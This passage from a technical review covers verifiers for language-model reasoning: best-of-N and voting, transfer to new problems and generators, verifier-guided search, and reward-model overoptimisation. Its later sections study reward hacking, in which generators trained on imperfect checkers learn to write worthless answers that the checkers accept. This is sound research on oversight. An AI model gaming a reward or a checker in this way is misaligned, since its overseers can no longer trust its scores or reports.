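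The researchers tested the verifier on 500 MATH problems with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 71.0% when it always chose the most probable token.

| Candidates | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 70.0% | 75.1% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Weighted voting | 72.7% | 76.1% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The verifier helped most with two candidates. Majority voting can't settle a disagreement between two answers, so it does no better than a single random attempt. Weighted voting picks the answer with the higher verifier score, just as best-of-2 does. With more candidates, the vote becomes more informative and the verifier adds less. Bondarenko and colleagues report a 10% improvement with eight candidates, but this is relative to the 71.0% baseline. Of the 7.2-point gain, majority voting accounts for 6.5 points. The verifier adds the other 0.7, which is no more than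 the typical variation between random draws of candidates. Even a gain this small can be worthwhile if it takes almost no extra compute.

### More candidates, more checks or longer reasoning

A system with extra computation can write more candidates, check each one more carefully or let the generator reason for longer. Montgomery and colleagues timed the writing and checking of candidates on a single H100 GPU. Writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem took about 24 minutes. Scoring them all with the classifier took 1.7 seconds, while checking each one twice with Shi and Jin's generative verifier took 57 minutes.

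Given 13.8 minutes per problem, the classifier combined with a vote beat the generative verifier by 15.3 points. This figure exaggerates the classifier's advantage because, according to the study's timings, that was only enough time to write one solution and check it twice with the generative verifier, while the classifier could choose from 16. At 15.7 minutes, enough for the generative verifier to check four solutions twice each, the classifier's lead was 2.8 points. Beyond 22.5 minutes, the generative verifier was ahead, as it was with larger budgets in the comparison by compute.

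A verifier can fail to select a correct solution if there are too few candidates to include one or too few checks to identify it. Singhi and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, the number of solutions should increase faster than the number of checks on each, though both should increase. Checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, their trained verifier improved accuracy by up to 30% relative to majority voting with the same number of solutions.

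Reasoning for longer also helps, but the compute required rises quickly. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), each doubling of solution length raised accuracy on competitive programming problems by about the same amount. At an average of 100,000 tokens per solution, one step of reinforcement learning took about four hours on 256 A100 GPUs. Part of that compute goes to attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones and requires work that grows with the square of the length. Making one solution ten times as long takes about 100 times the attention work, while generating ten separate solutions takes only ten times. The researchers therefore divided the reasoning among parallel threads, each of which repeatedly checks and revises its own solution. This allowed more than ten times as many tokens in total as was practical in a single solution during training.

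*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which reasoning beyond a certain length did worse than sampling in parallel with the same budget. Up to that length, a system can benefit from both longer reasoning and parallel sampling. Montgomery and colleagues cut off their generator's reasoning at various limits up to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose with the limit under every selection rule, and weighted voting beat majority voting at every limit.

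### When ranking pays for current models

Ranking is useful for a current reasoning model when extra attempts often succeed where the first one failed and choosing among them is cheap. It can still be a poor use of money if a better model costs less than the extra attempts. Yang and colleagues tested both conditions on five low-cost models, counting the cost of every call. Each model wrote three candidates per problem and was then prompted to pick one, so the judge was not a trained verifier.

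In mathematics, 209 of the 292 complete sets of three candidates contained a correct answer. Majority voting chose a correct answer in 182 sets, and the judge did so in 186 if the system returned the first available candidate whenever the judge failed to choose. A perfect judge would have gained 27 correct answers over voting. This one gained only four, too few to rule out chance. Leaving out the judge reduced the cost by 12% to 21%.

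DeepSeek V4.1 Flash benefited most. It solved 46 of 60 problems with one attempt, 50 with a vote among three candidates and 52 with the judge. At full price, voting cost $0.144 per problem and using the judge cost $0.176 per problem in total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt, for $0.103. No verifier could have closed that gap, because Flash's three candidates included a correct answer to only 54 of the problems. DeepSeek charges half price outside peak hours, which reduced the total with the judge to $0.088 and makes it a reasonable choice for a user who can accept lower accuracy.

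Flash also critiqued and revised a single solution. This solved 48 problems and added $0.045 to the cost of one attempt, while the three-way vote solved 50 and added $0.093. Both methods gained about the same number of correct answers per added dollar, though a difference of two problems in 60 is too small to rank them.

Programming tasks often come with a few public examples of correct input and output. Testing candidate programs on these examples takes little compute but can miss errors. The five models solved 419 of 500 tasks with one attempt each. Choosing the candidate that passed the most public examples raised this to 453, out of 457 tasks with a known correct candidate. When the judge chose instead, the total was only 376, mostly because it often returned no usable choice. Using the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Asking the judge to break ties on the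 public examples did not help.

The weaker models gained the most from this selection. GLM-5 went from solving 66 of 100 tasks to solving 87. But Flash solved 99 with one attempt at each, at $0.013 per task, so switching to Flash was cheaper and more effective than ranking GLM-5's programs.

Ranking complete solutions is harder for agents that act in the world, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a file. On tasks that involve using apps, Yang and colleagues had each model draft two or four plans, choose one and carry out only that one. Average accuracy was more than 4 points lower than when the models acted directly. Some models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of ranking plans.

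## When a verifier works on new problems and new generators

Most of the trained verifiers described so far judged solutions from the same model that wrote their training examples, on the same kind of problem. In use, a verifier may face harder problems, a different subject or an unfamiliar generator. Experiments often make two of these changes at once, so it can be hard to tell which one reduced accuracy.

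### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tested whether generative verifiers trained only on grade-school problems from GSM8K could judge solutions to harder problems. On 500 competition problems from MATH, the generator solved 28% with a single attempt. A generative verifier built on Gemma2-9B raised this to 44.6% by choosing among 32 solutions per problem, outperforming majority voting. With only five solutions per problem, it matched the accuracy that a classifier trained on the same GSM8K problems reached with 32. However, it wrote 32 checks for each solution, or 160 checks for five solutions, so it probably didn't save computation even though it needed fewer solutions.

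The verifier removed about three quarters of the generator's failures on GSM8K but less than a quarter on MATH. Some of the difference comes from the generator, which is less likely to produce any correct candidates for a hard problem.

One MATH problem shows how grade-school training can carry over to harder problems. It asks for the slope and intercept of a line. One solution correctly reached y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2, but then simplified the constant to −23/2 instead of −1 − 12 = −13. Although the problem is beyond grade-school level, this mistake is in elementary arithmetic. The classifier gave the solution a score of 0.83. The generative verifier redid the arithmetic and rejected it, with an average score of 0.44 over its checks, though it was much less certain than it had been about Tim's cable package.

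Zhang and colleagues also used mathematics tests from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, as it had for the verifiers' training data, so only the problems were new.

| MMLU test | Single attempt | Classifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
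| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The classifier achieved most of the improvement on every test, including 22.6 of the 23.9 points in high-school mathematics. The generative verifier's lead was larger on the two college-level tests, but each has only 100 questions, so the lead is only three or four questions.

The verifiers described earlier that were near-perfect on simple text tasks had to transfer to longer problems. They trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for lists of five or six, which can be checked by the same method.

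In a more limited test of V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues trained generators and verifiers on GSM8K and tested them on 150 MATH problems. The problems came from the easiest of MATH's five levels, covered only algebra, prealgebra, number theory, and counting and probability, and had plain numerical answers. V-STaR did better than the other self-training and verifier methods, and three rounds of training did better than one round with the same number of solutions. With only 150 problems, though, each score has a standard error of up to four points. The methods also used different generators, so better candidates may explain part of V-STaR's lead. The researchers found the same ranking when they trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks.

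A more capable verifier doesn't always help with hard problems. Zhou and colleagues compared how well 15 models solved problems with how well they judged solutions. The models were prompted to judge, not trained as verifiers. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard logic and reading problems, it was below 50%. Zhang and colleagues tested trained verifiers with 2 to 9 billion parameters and found that the larger ones transferred better to MATH.

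### Solutions from a new generator

A verifier learns to detect the mistakes in its training examples, and a different generator may make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, in the generators' solutions. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors, and their remaining mistakes were subtler, such as overlooking a case early on.

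The same verifier can accept a larger share of wrong solutions when the generator changes. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions, 10% of those with arithmetic slips and 60% of those that misread the problem. A weak generator is right 30% of the time, and 80% of its mistakes are slips, with the rest misreadings. The verifier accepts 20% of its wrong solutions, and filtering raises the correct share from 30% to 66%. A stronger generator is right 70% of the time, but 80% of its mistakes are misreadings and the rest are slips. The verifier accepts half of its wrong solutions, and filtering raises the correct share only from 70% to 81%. If retraining the verifier on the stronger generator's solutions lowered its acceptance rate for misreadings to 20% and left its other acceptance rates unchanged, the correct share after filtering would be 92%.

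Zhou and colleagues measured the same pattern with GPT-4o as the verifier. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B before GPT-4o filtered their solutions, but only 2.5 points higher afterward. The weaker model gained more because its mistakes were easier to detect. For strong generators, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, since neither verifier detected many of the generators' mistakes.

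The earlier results from *Generate & Rank*, V-STaR and *Math-Shepherd* suggest that retraining the verifier on fresh examples helps. But in all three, both the generator and the verifier's training examples changed, so none isolates the effect of retraining the verifier.

Kwon and colleagues came closer to isolating it in *SAFE*. Their verifier, built on Qwen3-8B, checks each step of an answer against supplied documents and gives the generator instructions for correcting a faulty one. They first trained it on deliberately inserted errors, then added 848 examples based on recurring failures such as confusing similar names or mishandling numerical comparisons. These examples made up less than a tenth of the training set but raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average and by 4.2 points on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets.

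The finished verifier helped five generators from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, raising their average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%. Two stronger models improved less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, gains of only nine and ten answers on 300 questions. Much of the benefit came from the suggested corrections. When the verifier explained an error without saying how to fix it, accuracy was 2.0 to 7.5 points lower for the three generators tested. The study shows that a verifier's feedback can transfer between generators, but its scores may still rank their finished solutions poorly.

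Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained verifiers on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and used them to choose among 16 solutions from each of four other models. A generative outcome verifier, which writes a check and gives one verdict on the whole solution, did best overall on both familiar and unfamiliar generators. A verifier therefore does not always need retraining for a new generator, although only one of the four models, Llama-3.1-70B, was much larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

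### Solutions from the same model family

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model is worse at judging solutions like its own. On nine sets of problems, they prompted each of 37 models to verify its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. Verification helped least when a model judged its own solutions and most when it judged those from another family. Among models trained for reasoning, such as Qwen3, the gain from self-verification was close to zero.

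Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were textually similar to their own, even across families. A model that tends to make a certain mistake may also accept that mistake in another model's solution.

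Another explanation is that some models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, few remain for it to find in a second check.

Self-verification can still help if it is thorough enough, as it did when Qwen3-4B used Lee and Liang's series of checks. Lu and colleagues used only one check per solution, and their averages include tasks on which verification seldom helps. In *SAFE*, self-verification raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 66.6% to 74.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 80.7% to 75.1%.

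Training a verifier for the task can also make it useful to generators from its own model family. Kwon and colleagues' verifier started from Qwen3-8B and still raised that model's accuracy by 5.7 points. It may have helped other families more. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-4B started at nearly the same accuracy (77.8% and 78.0%), but Gemma gained 8.4 points and Qwen gained 6.3. However, Gemma is three times as large, so it may have made better use of the feedback.

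### Better solvers and better verifiers

Zhou and colleagues found their correlation between solving and judging by comparing different models, so it doesn't show that training one model to solve more problems will make it a better verifier. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Guided Verifier* (2026) on problems that combine text and images. Their verifier comments on each step while the solver is still working. For the test, they replaced this verifier with copies of the solver saved at five points during reinforcement learning.

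| Verifier guiding the solver | MathVerse | MathVista geometry | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 49.6% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| Solver after 120 steps | 49.5% | 77.4% | 68.9% |
| Solver after 240 steps | 49.4% | 77.9% | 67.2% |
| Model trained as a verifier | 51.1% | 77.9% | 72.1% |

The later copies guided the solver slightly better on geometry, no better on MathVerse and worse on MMMU, which covers many subjects. The last row is a model of the same size trained on just 2,792 dialogues in which a verifier corrected a solver's mistakes. Sun and colleagues conclude that verification is a separate ability that needs its own training, which is too strong given their other results. Without any such training, GPT-4o guided the solver to 52.3% on MathVerse and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.6%, both above the trained verifier, so general ability also matters. The scores measure the accuracy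 of the solver and verifier together, not how many mistakes the verifier found.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a similar split in language models that judged their own solutions after reinforcement learning. As the models got better at solving problems, they also got better at judging whether a whole solution was right, but they could get worse at judging single steps. A model trained to use tools over many turns judged steps better than the models trained on a single subject, including on mathematics and programming problems.

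### Other subjects

Some subjects seem to suit verification better than others. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME than on science, social science or everyday knowledge. To check a fact, a verifier usually has to have learned it already. Matrix multiplication is mathematical, but it also showed smaller gains because the verifier has no obvious shortcut to the product.

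These verifiers were prompted rather than trained, and training may help in subjects that rely on knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Their generative outcome verifier improved results in all 14. It also beat the other kinds of verifier on GPQA Diamond, a science test it had not trained on.

In mathematics, the same researchers found, as earlier work would predict, that process classifiers did better than outcome classifiers and generative verifiers did better than both. Across the 14 subjects, the two classifiers performed about equally and the generative process verifier did worse. However, the step labels also came from different sources. People had labelled the steps in the mathematics data, which came from PRM800K, while Llama-3.1-70B had labelled the steps for the other subjects. Lee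 and colleagues showed separately that process classifiers lose accuracy quickly when some of their step labels are wrong.

They also trained verifiers on one subject at a time. These classifiers did much worse than classifiers trained on all 14 subjects, even on the subject they were trained on, while the generative verifiers did only slightly worse and sometimes better. A generative verifier probably draws more on what the language model has already learned, so it needs fewer examples. The generative verifiers also did better than the classifiers on medical and legal exams outside the training data, but that test covered only two small generators, because the others did worse than guessing. The generative outcome verifier took 0.057 seconds on average to check a solution, more than 100 times as long as a classifier.

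### Long solutions

Reasoning models write much longer solutions than the ones on which many verifiers trained, and the extra length is a particular problem for process verifiers, which judge every step. Suppose a verifier rejects any solution with a failed step, and wrongly fails 2% of correct steps. If these mistakes are independent, a correct solution of 10 steps passes 82% of the time, but one of 50 steps passes only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that, under assumptions about how step errors vary and correlate, a process verifier's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of its score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An outcome verifier's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length.

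Their measurements on the 14 subjects partly support this. As solutions grew longer, the process verifiers' verdicts became clearly less accurate than the outcome verifiers'. The generative process verifier also gained less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions (correlation −0.61). The correlations for the other three verifiers ranged from −0.06 to 0.40, which could easily be chance with only 14 subjects.

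A process verifier also tends to reject solutions that contain a mistake but still reach the right answer. These made up 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels. Process verifiers judged them poorly, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned more thoroughly that nothing after an error can be correct. Outcome verifiers did better. Their performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, which shows that they did not rely on the final answer alone.

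Whether rejecting such a solution is a mistake depends on the verifier's purpose. A system that returns answers to users should accept a solution that corrects its own error, but a filter for training data may do well to reject one that is right by luck. Lee and colleagues' measure counts both kinds of solution as correct. *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit and colleagues, instead marks a step as wrong if it depends on any earlier mistake.

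Filtering the verifier's own training data can make the length problem worse. To train the generative verifiers, Lee and colleagues had QwQ-32B write checks and kept those that agreed with the labels. A check for the outcome verifier had to match only one label, while a check for the process verifier had to match every step label up to the first mistake, which checks of long solutions rarely did. The filter left 171,780 checks for the outcome verifier and 94,156 for the process verifier, whose training examples were much shorter than the solutions it later judged. The process verifier did worst in the subjects where this length mismatch was largest. The strict filter may not be the full cause, though. When the researchers relaxed it and had a stronger model correct the labels, they kept more checks, but the length mismatch hardly shrank and the verifier did not improve.

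Newer benchmarks test error detection in long reasoning directly. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests process verifiers and prompted models on long solutions by models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses records of models working with tools. On the longest quarter of these records, performance generally declined less for leading models than for small open ones. A version of Gemini without written reasoning got much worse, while one that reasoned before judging stayed fairly stable. When models failed, they typically overlooked small factual errors in long text, faulty tool calls, or agents that kept repeating a failed action.

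The strength of the judge also matters on *Hard2Verify*. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each better than the open model gpt-oss-120b at finding defects in the benchmark's solutions. These judges were all prompted general-purpose models, so the results don't show how a trained verifier would do on reasoning this long.

### How well supported each condition is

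The conditions below differ in how much evidence they have, and three of them rest on a single study.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A verifier trained on easy mathematics helps on harder mathematics | Two studies: Zhang and colleagues on several tests, Hosseini and colleagues on 150 easy problems |
| Written checks transfer better than classifier scores | Two studies of trained verifiers, by Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues |
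| Mistakes by stronger generators are harder to detect | One systematic study, by Zhou and colleagues, of prompted verifiers |
| Fresh examples of a generator's mistakes improve a verifier | Several studies, with the most direct test by Kwon and colleagues |
| A verifier from another model family works better | One study, by Lu and colleagues, of prompted verifiers |
| Training a model to solve problems is not enough to make it a better verifier | Two studies: Sun and colleagues on visual problems, *To Mix or To Merge* on single steps |
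| Outcome verifiers cope better than process verifiers with long solutions outside mathematics | One study, by Lee and colleagues, with machine-made step labels |

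## How verifiers are exploited by search and by training

A verifier's average accuracy describes how well it judges typical solutions, but best-of-N returns the solution with the highest score. A solution can score highest because it is correct or because the verifier overrates it. As N grows, the candidates include more overrated solutions, and best-of-N is more likely to return one. Training a generator on the scores can make the problem worse, because the generator can learn to write overrated solutions more often.

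### Rare wrong solutions with the highest scores

Suppose that one in 1,000 solutions a generator writes to a problem is wrong but the verifier scores it above every correct one. The chance that N candidates include at least one such solution is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 10% with 100 candidates, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200.

Suppose also that the verifier ranks all other wrong solutions below every correct one. Best-of-N then succeeds if the candidates include a correct solution and no overrated one. If p is the chance that any one candidate is correct, the chance of success is

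0.999^N − (0.999 − p)^N

The first term is the chance of drawing no overrated solution. The second term removes the cases where every candidate is an ordinary wrong solution.

| Candidates | Easier problem (p = 30%) | Harder problem (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 10 | 96% | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 57% |
| 400 | 67% | 66% |
| 3,200 | 4% | 4% |

The best number of candidates is about 16 for the easier problem and 240 for the harder one, so no single number suits both. This verifier is excellent by most measures, since it misjudges only one solution in 1,000.

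A vote among the top-ranked candidates protects against this kind of error. With 3,200 candidates for the harder problem, the generator writes about 32 correct solutions and three overrated ones on average. Best-of-N returns one of the three, but the 30 highest-scoring candidates would include about 27 correct solutions, which would easily win a vote. Voting adds almost no computation, but it fails if overrated solutions that share an answer outnumber correct ones near the top.

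### Measurements with more candidates

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that with a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on GSM8K rose as the number of candidate solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. They suggested that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefit of a wider search. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, so the largest searches may also have produced kinds of solutions that were rare in its training data.

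One remedy is to sample fewer candidates. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" used 100 per problem, which kept most of the gain for a quarter of the computation that 400 would have needed. But a low limit lowers accuracy on hard problems, because correct solutions to them are rare. Developers also need problems with reference answers to choose the limit, because the highest verifier score never falls as candidates are added, even when accuracy does.

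The limit on the number of candidates can be much lower for other verifiers. Hosseini and colleagues found a limit of four for their classifier on GSM8K. On MBPP, the classifier fell behind the V-STaR verifier with more than 16 candidates. The V-STaR verifier's accuracy levelled off at about 16 candidates but did not fall with up to 64.

Retraining on new samples improved V-STaR's accuracy, but the one-round and three-round versions both levelled off at about 16 candidates. Each extra round required generating new solutions to every training problem and labelling them with an answer checker.

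Another option is to accept only solutions that several verifiers all score highly, but verifiers often make the same mistakes, as Iyengar's eight judges did. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states its conclusion, that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Each added verifier also has to score every candidate, so three verifiers of equal size take three times as much compute to run as one.

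### Verifiers that steer a search

A verifier can guide the generator while it writes, instead of ranking finished solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a common way of doing this, called step-level beam search. The generator writes several possible first steps, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the b steps with the highest scores. The generator then continues each of these in several ways, and the system again keeps the b highest-scoring candidates, repeating the process until b solutions are complete. In the main experiments, the generator wrote eight continuations for every one that the system kept.

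Yu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems. One verifier was an outcome verifier that estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from an unfinished solution. The other was a process verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* step labels. They compared each search with repeated sampling, in which the generator independently writes the same number of complete solutions. They measured pass@N and did not test how well a verifier could choose among the finished solutions.

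Verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but fell behind as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, search with the process verifier initially led by more than 20 percentage points in the share of problems solved. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome verifier at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

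The table shows how many points search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath at each of MATH's five difficulty levels. For the last two rows, the researchers excluded all problems of the tested level from training.

| MATH problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
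| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search generally fell further behind independent sampling on harder problems, and even further behind on difficulty levels missing from training. Search is supposed to be most useful on hard problems, since independent attempts seldom solve them. Search also had the advantage of generating about eight times as much text for the same number of finished solutions.

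Repeated sampling outperforms search because its attempts are independent, so an early mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In a search, one bad round of selection can discard every promising path. If the verifier keeps at least one promising path 95% of the time in each round, a search with ten rounds will still have one at the end only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Yu and colleagues examined why searches failed when the outcome verifier kept eight of 64 partial solutions at each step. They called a partial solution valid if the generator could complete it to the right answer at least once in 4 tries on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the generator had written valid partial solutions but the verifier had discarded them all. In the rest, the generator had written no valid partial solutions at some step. These figures may overstate how many failures the verifier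 caused, because a flawed partial solution counts as valid if just one completion happens to reach the right answer.

Raising the number of candidate first steps to as many as 256 meant that more problems had at least one valid step, but the verifier's success at keeping one barely rose, levelled off or even fell. The verifier failed most often when valid paths were rare.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to rely less on the verifier. One was to choose the surviving paths at random, giving higher-scored paths better chances. This raised how often the system kept a valid path by up to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.8 on the levels missing from training, with almost no extra computation. The other was to finish each path once and have the verifier score the complete solution, which gained at most 6.0 points and required generating far more text. They measured only the selection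 steps, so it isn't clear how many more problems either method would solve. Beyond 4 to 16 solutions, their results favor the simpler approach of sampling complete solutions and using the verifier only at the end.

### The overoptimisation curve

The standard early measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models that predict which of two responses people will prefer, not verifiers of correctness. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences, then optimised responses for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

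They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N−1)/N, with a natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score is

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. In best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

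Because d grows very slowly with N, the curve is flat near its peak. If a verifier's accuracy followed the same curve and peaked at 400 candidates, 100 candidates would give 98% of the largest gain and 3,200 would give 96%. The collapse in the worked model is much steeper because the model assumes that the same fraction of solutions is overrated on every problem.

Even if the proxy has no special weakness, true quality will improve less than the proxy score. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average only half of any increase in score is real. True quality would still rise with the score, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so this kind of noise can't be the full explanation.

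Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the data matters. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds risk without adding gain. More data raises the achievable gain slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but increases the gain by only 41%.

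### Why training can go further than filtering

One round of filtering chooses among solutions that the generator already writes. If one in 1,000 is overrated and the filter accepts half of all solutions, at most two in 1,000 of the accepted ones are overrated. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and the generator writes new solutions after every update. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, whereas for best-of-N it grew roughly with the logarithm of N. After hundreds of updates, a generator can write kinds of solutions that it would almost never have written at the start and that were absent from the verifier's training data. It can drift towards whatever the verifier scores highest, as the models in Yi's theory do over repeated rounds of filtering.

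Moya and colleagues worked out when this drift lowers accuracy. They assume the verifier accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones. If A is the fraction of all solutions it accepts and q is the fraction of accepted solutions that are wrong, accuracy is A(1 − q). Suppose training raises A from 60% to 80% and q from 20% to 50%. The average reward rises by a third, but accuracy falls from 48% to 40%.

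Two effects change q. First, accepted wrong solutions contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they become harder to displace as they spread. Second, updates that favor correct solutions over rejected ones can make accepted errors either more or less likely. They can become more likely if, for instance, they share a style with correct solutions. In one simulation, accuracy kept improving when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

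Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Early stopping takes little compute and can preserve the best result, but choosing when to stop requires some measure of true quality.

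### Rule-based and model-based rewards

Huang and colleagues compared several rewards in long runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. All the rewards came from answer checkers, which could use a reference answer for each problem. One run used only fixed rules. In the others, a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 1,000 training problems, which gave a more accurate measure to compare with the reward.

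Training with only rules to check answers raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 41.0% to 55.0%. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model, not yet trained to judge answers, to re-examine those the rules rejected raised accuracy to 57.3% and made training take 25.7% longer. The researchers then trained this model to judge answers better. On a fixed set of answers, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%.

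The improved checker did worse when used as a reward. For about 450 iterations, its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. Then the reward jumped and the grades fell steeply, because the generator had started to produce worthless answers that the checker accepted. The best checkpoint from before the collapse averaged 55.6%, hardly better than rules alone. On a second training set, accuracy was 55.5% with the trained checker and 58.7% with the untrained one.

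Huang and colleagues left this weakness open by passing an answer if either the rules or the model accepted it, so the generator only had to exploit the weaker of the two checkers. Requiring both to accept would have removed the weakness but brought back the rules' false rejections, which the small model was meant to correct.

A 3-billion-parameter checker that gives a direct verdict held up better. When it supplied the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. Huang and colleagues also deliberately attacked a range of checkers and found that the ones that write out their reasoning were generally easier to fool. They suggest that writing out the check gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. Generative verifiers did better than classifiers in several of the ranking experiments described earlier, so the best verifier for choosing among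 a few candidates may be a poor choice as a reward.

Rules remain a good choice when answers are simple. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly and found little difference when the answers were mostly numbers. When the answers were complicated mathematical expressions, the choice of reward mattered a great deal, and a strong model became important.

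Stronger judges also delay exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a judge marking the answers against a list of criteria. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of criteria. Another used gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the panel on 92%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Even in the second run, the panel rejected some of the criteria that the judge had newly credited.

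### Which mistakes do the damage

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of solutions to a problem. When they did this 20% of the time, the average share of tests passed stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct results, although the margin of error allows a loss of almost 3 points. Reversing a group's results reverses its update, so the average update keeps 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction.

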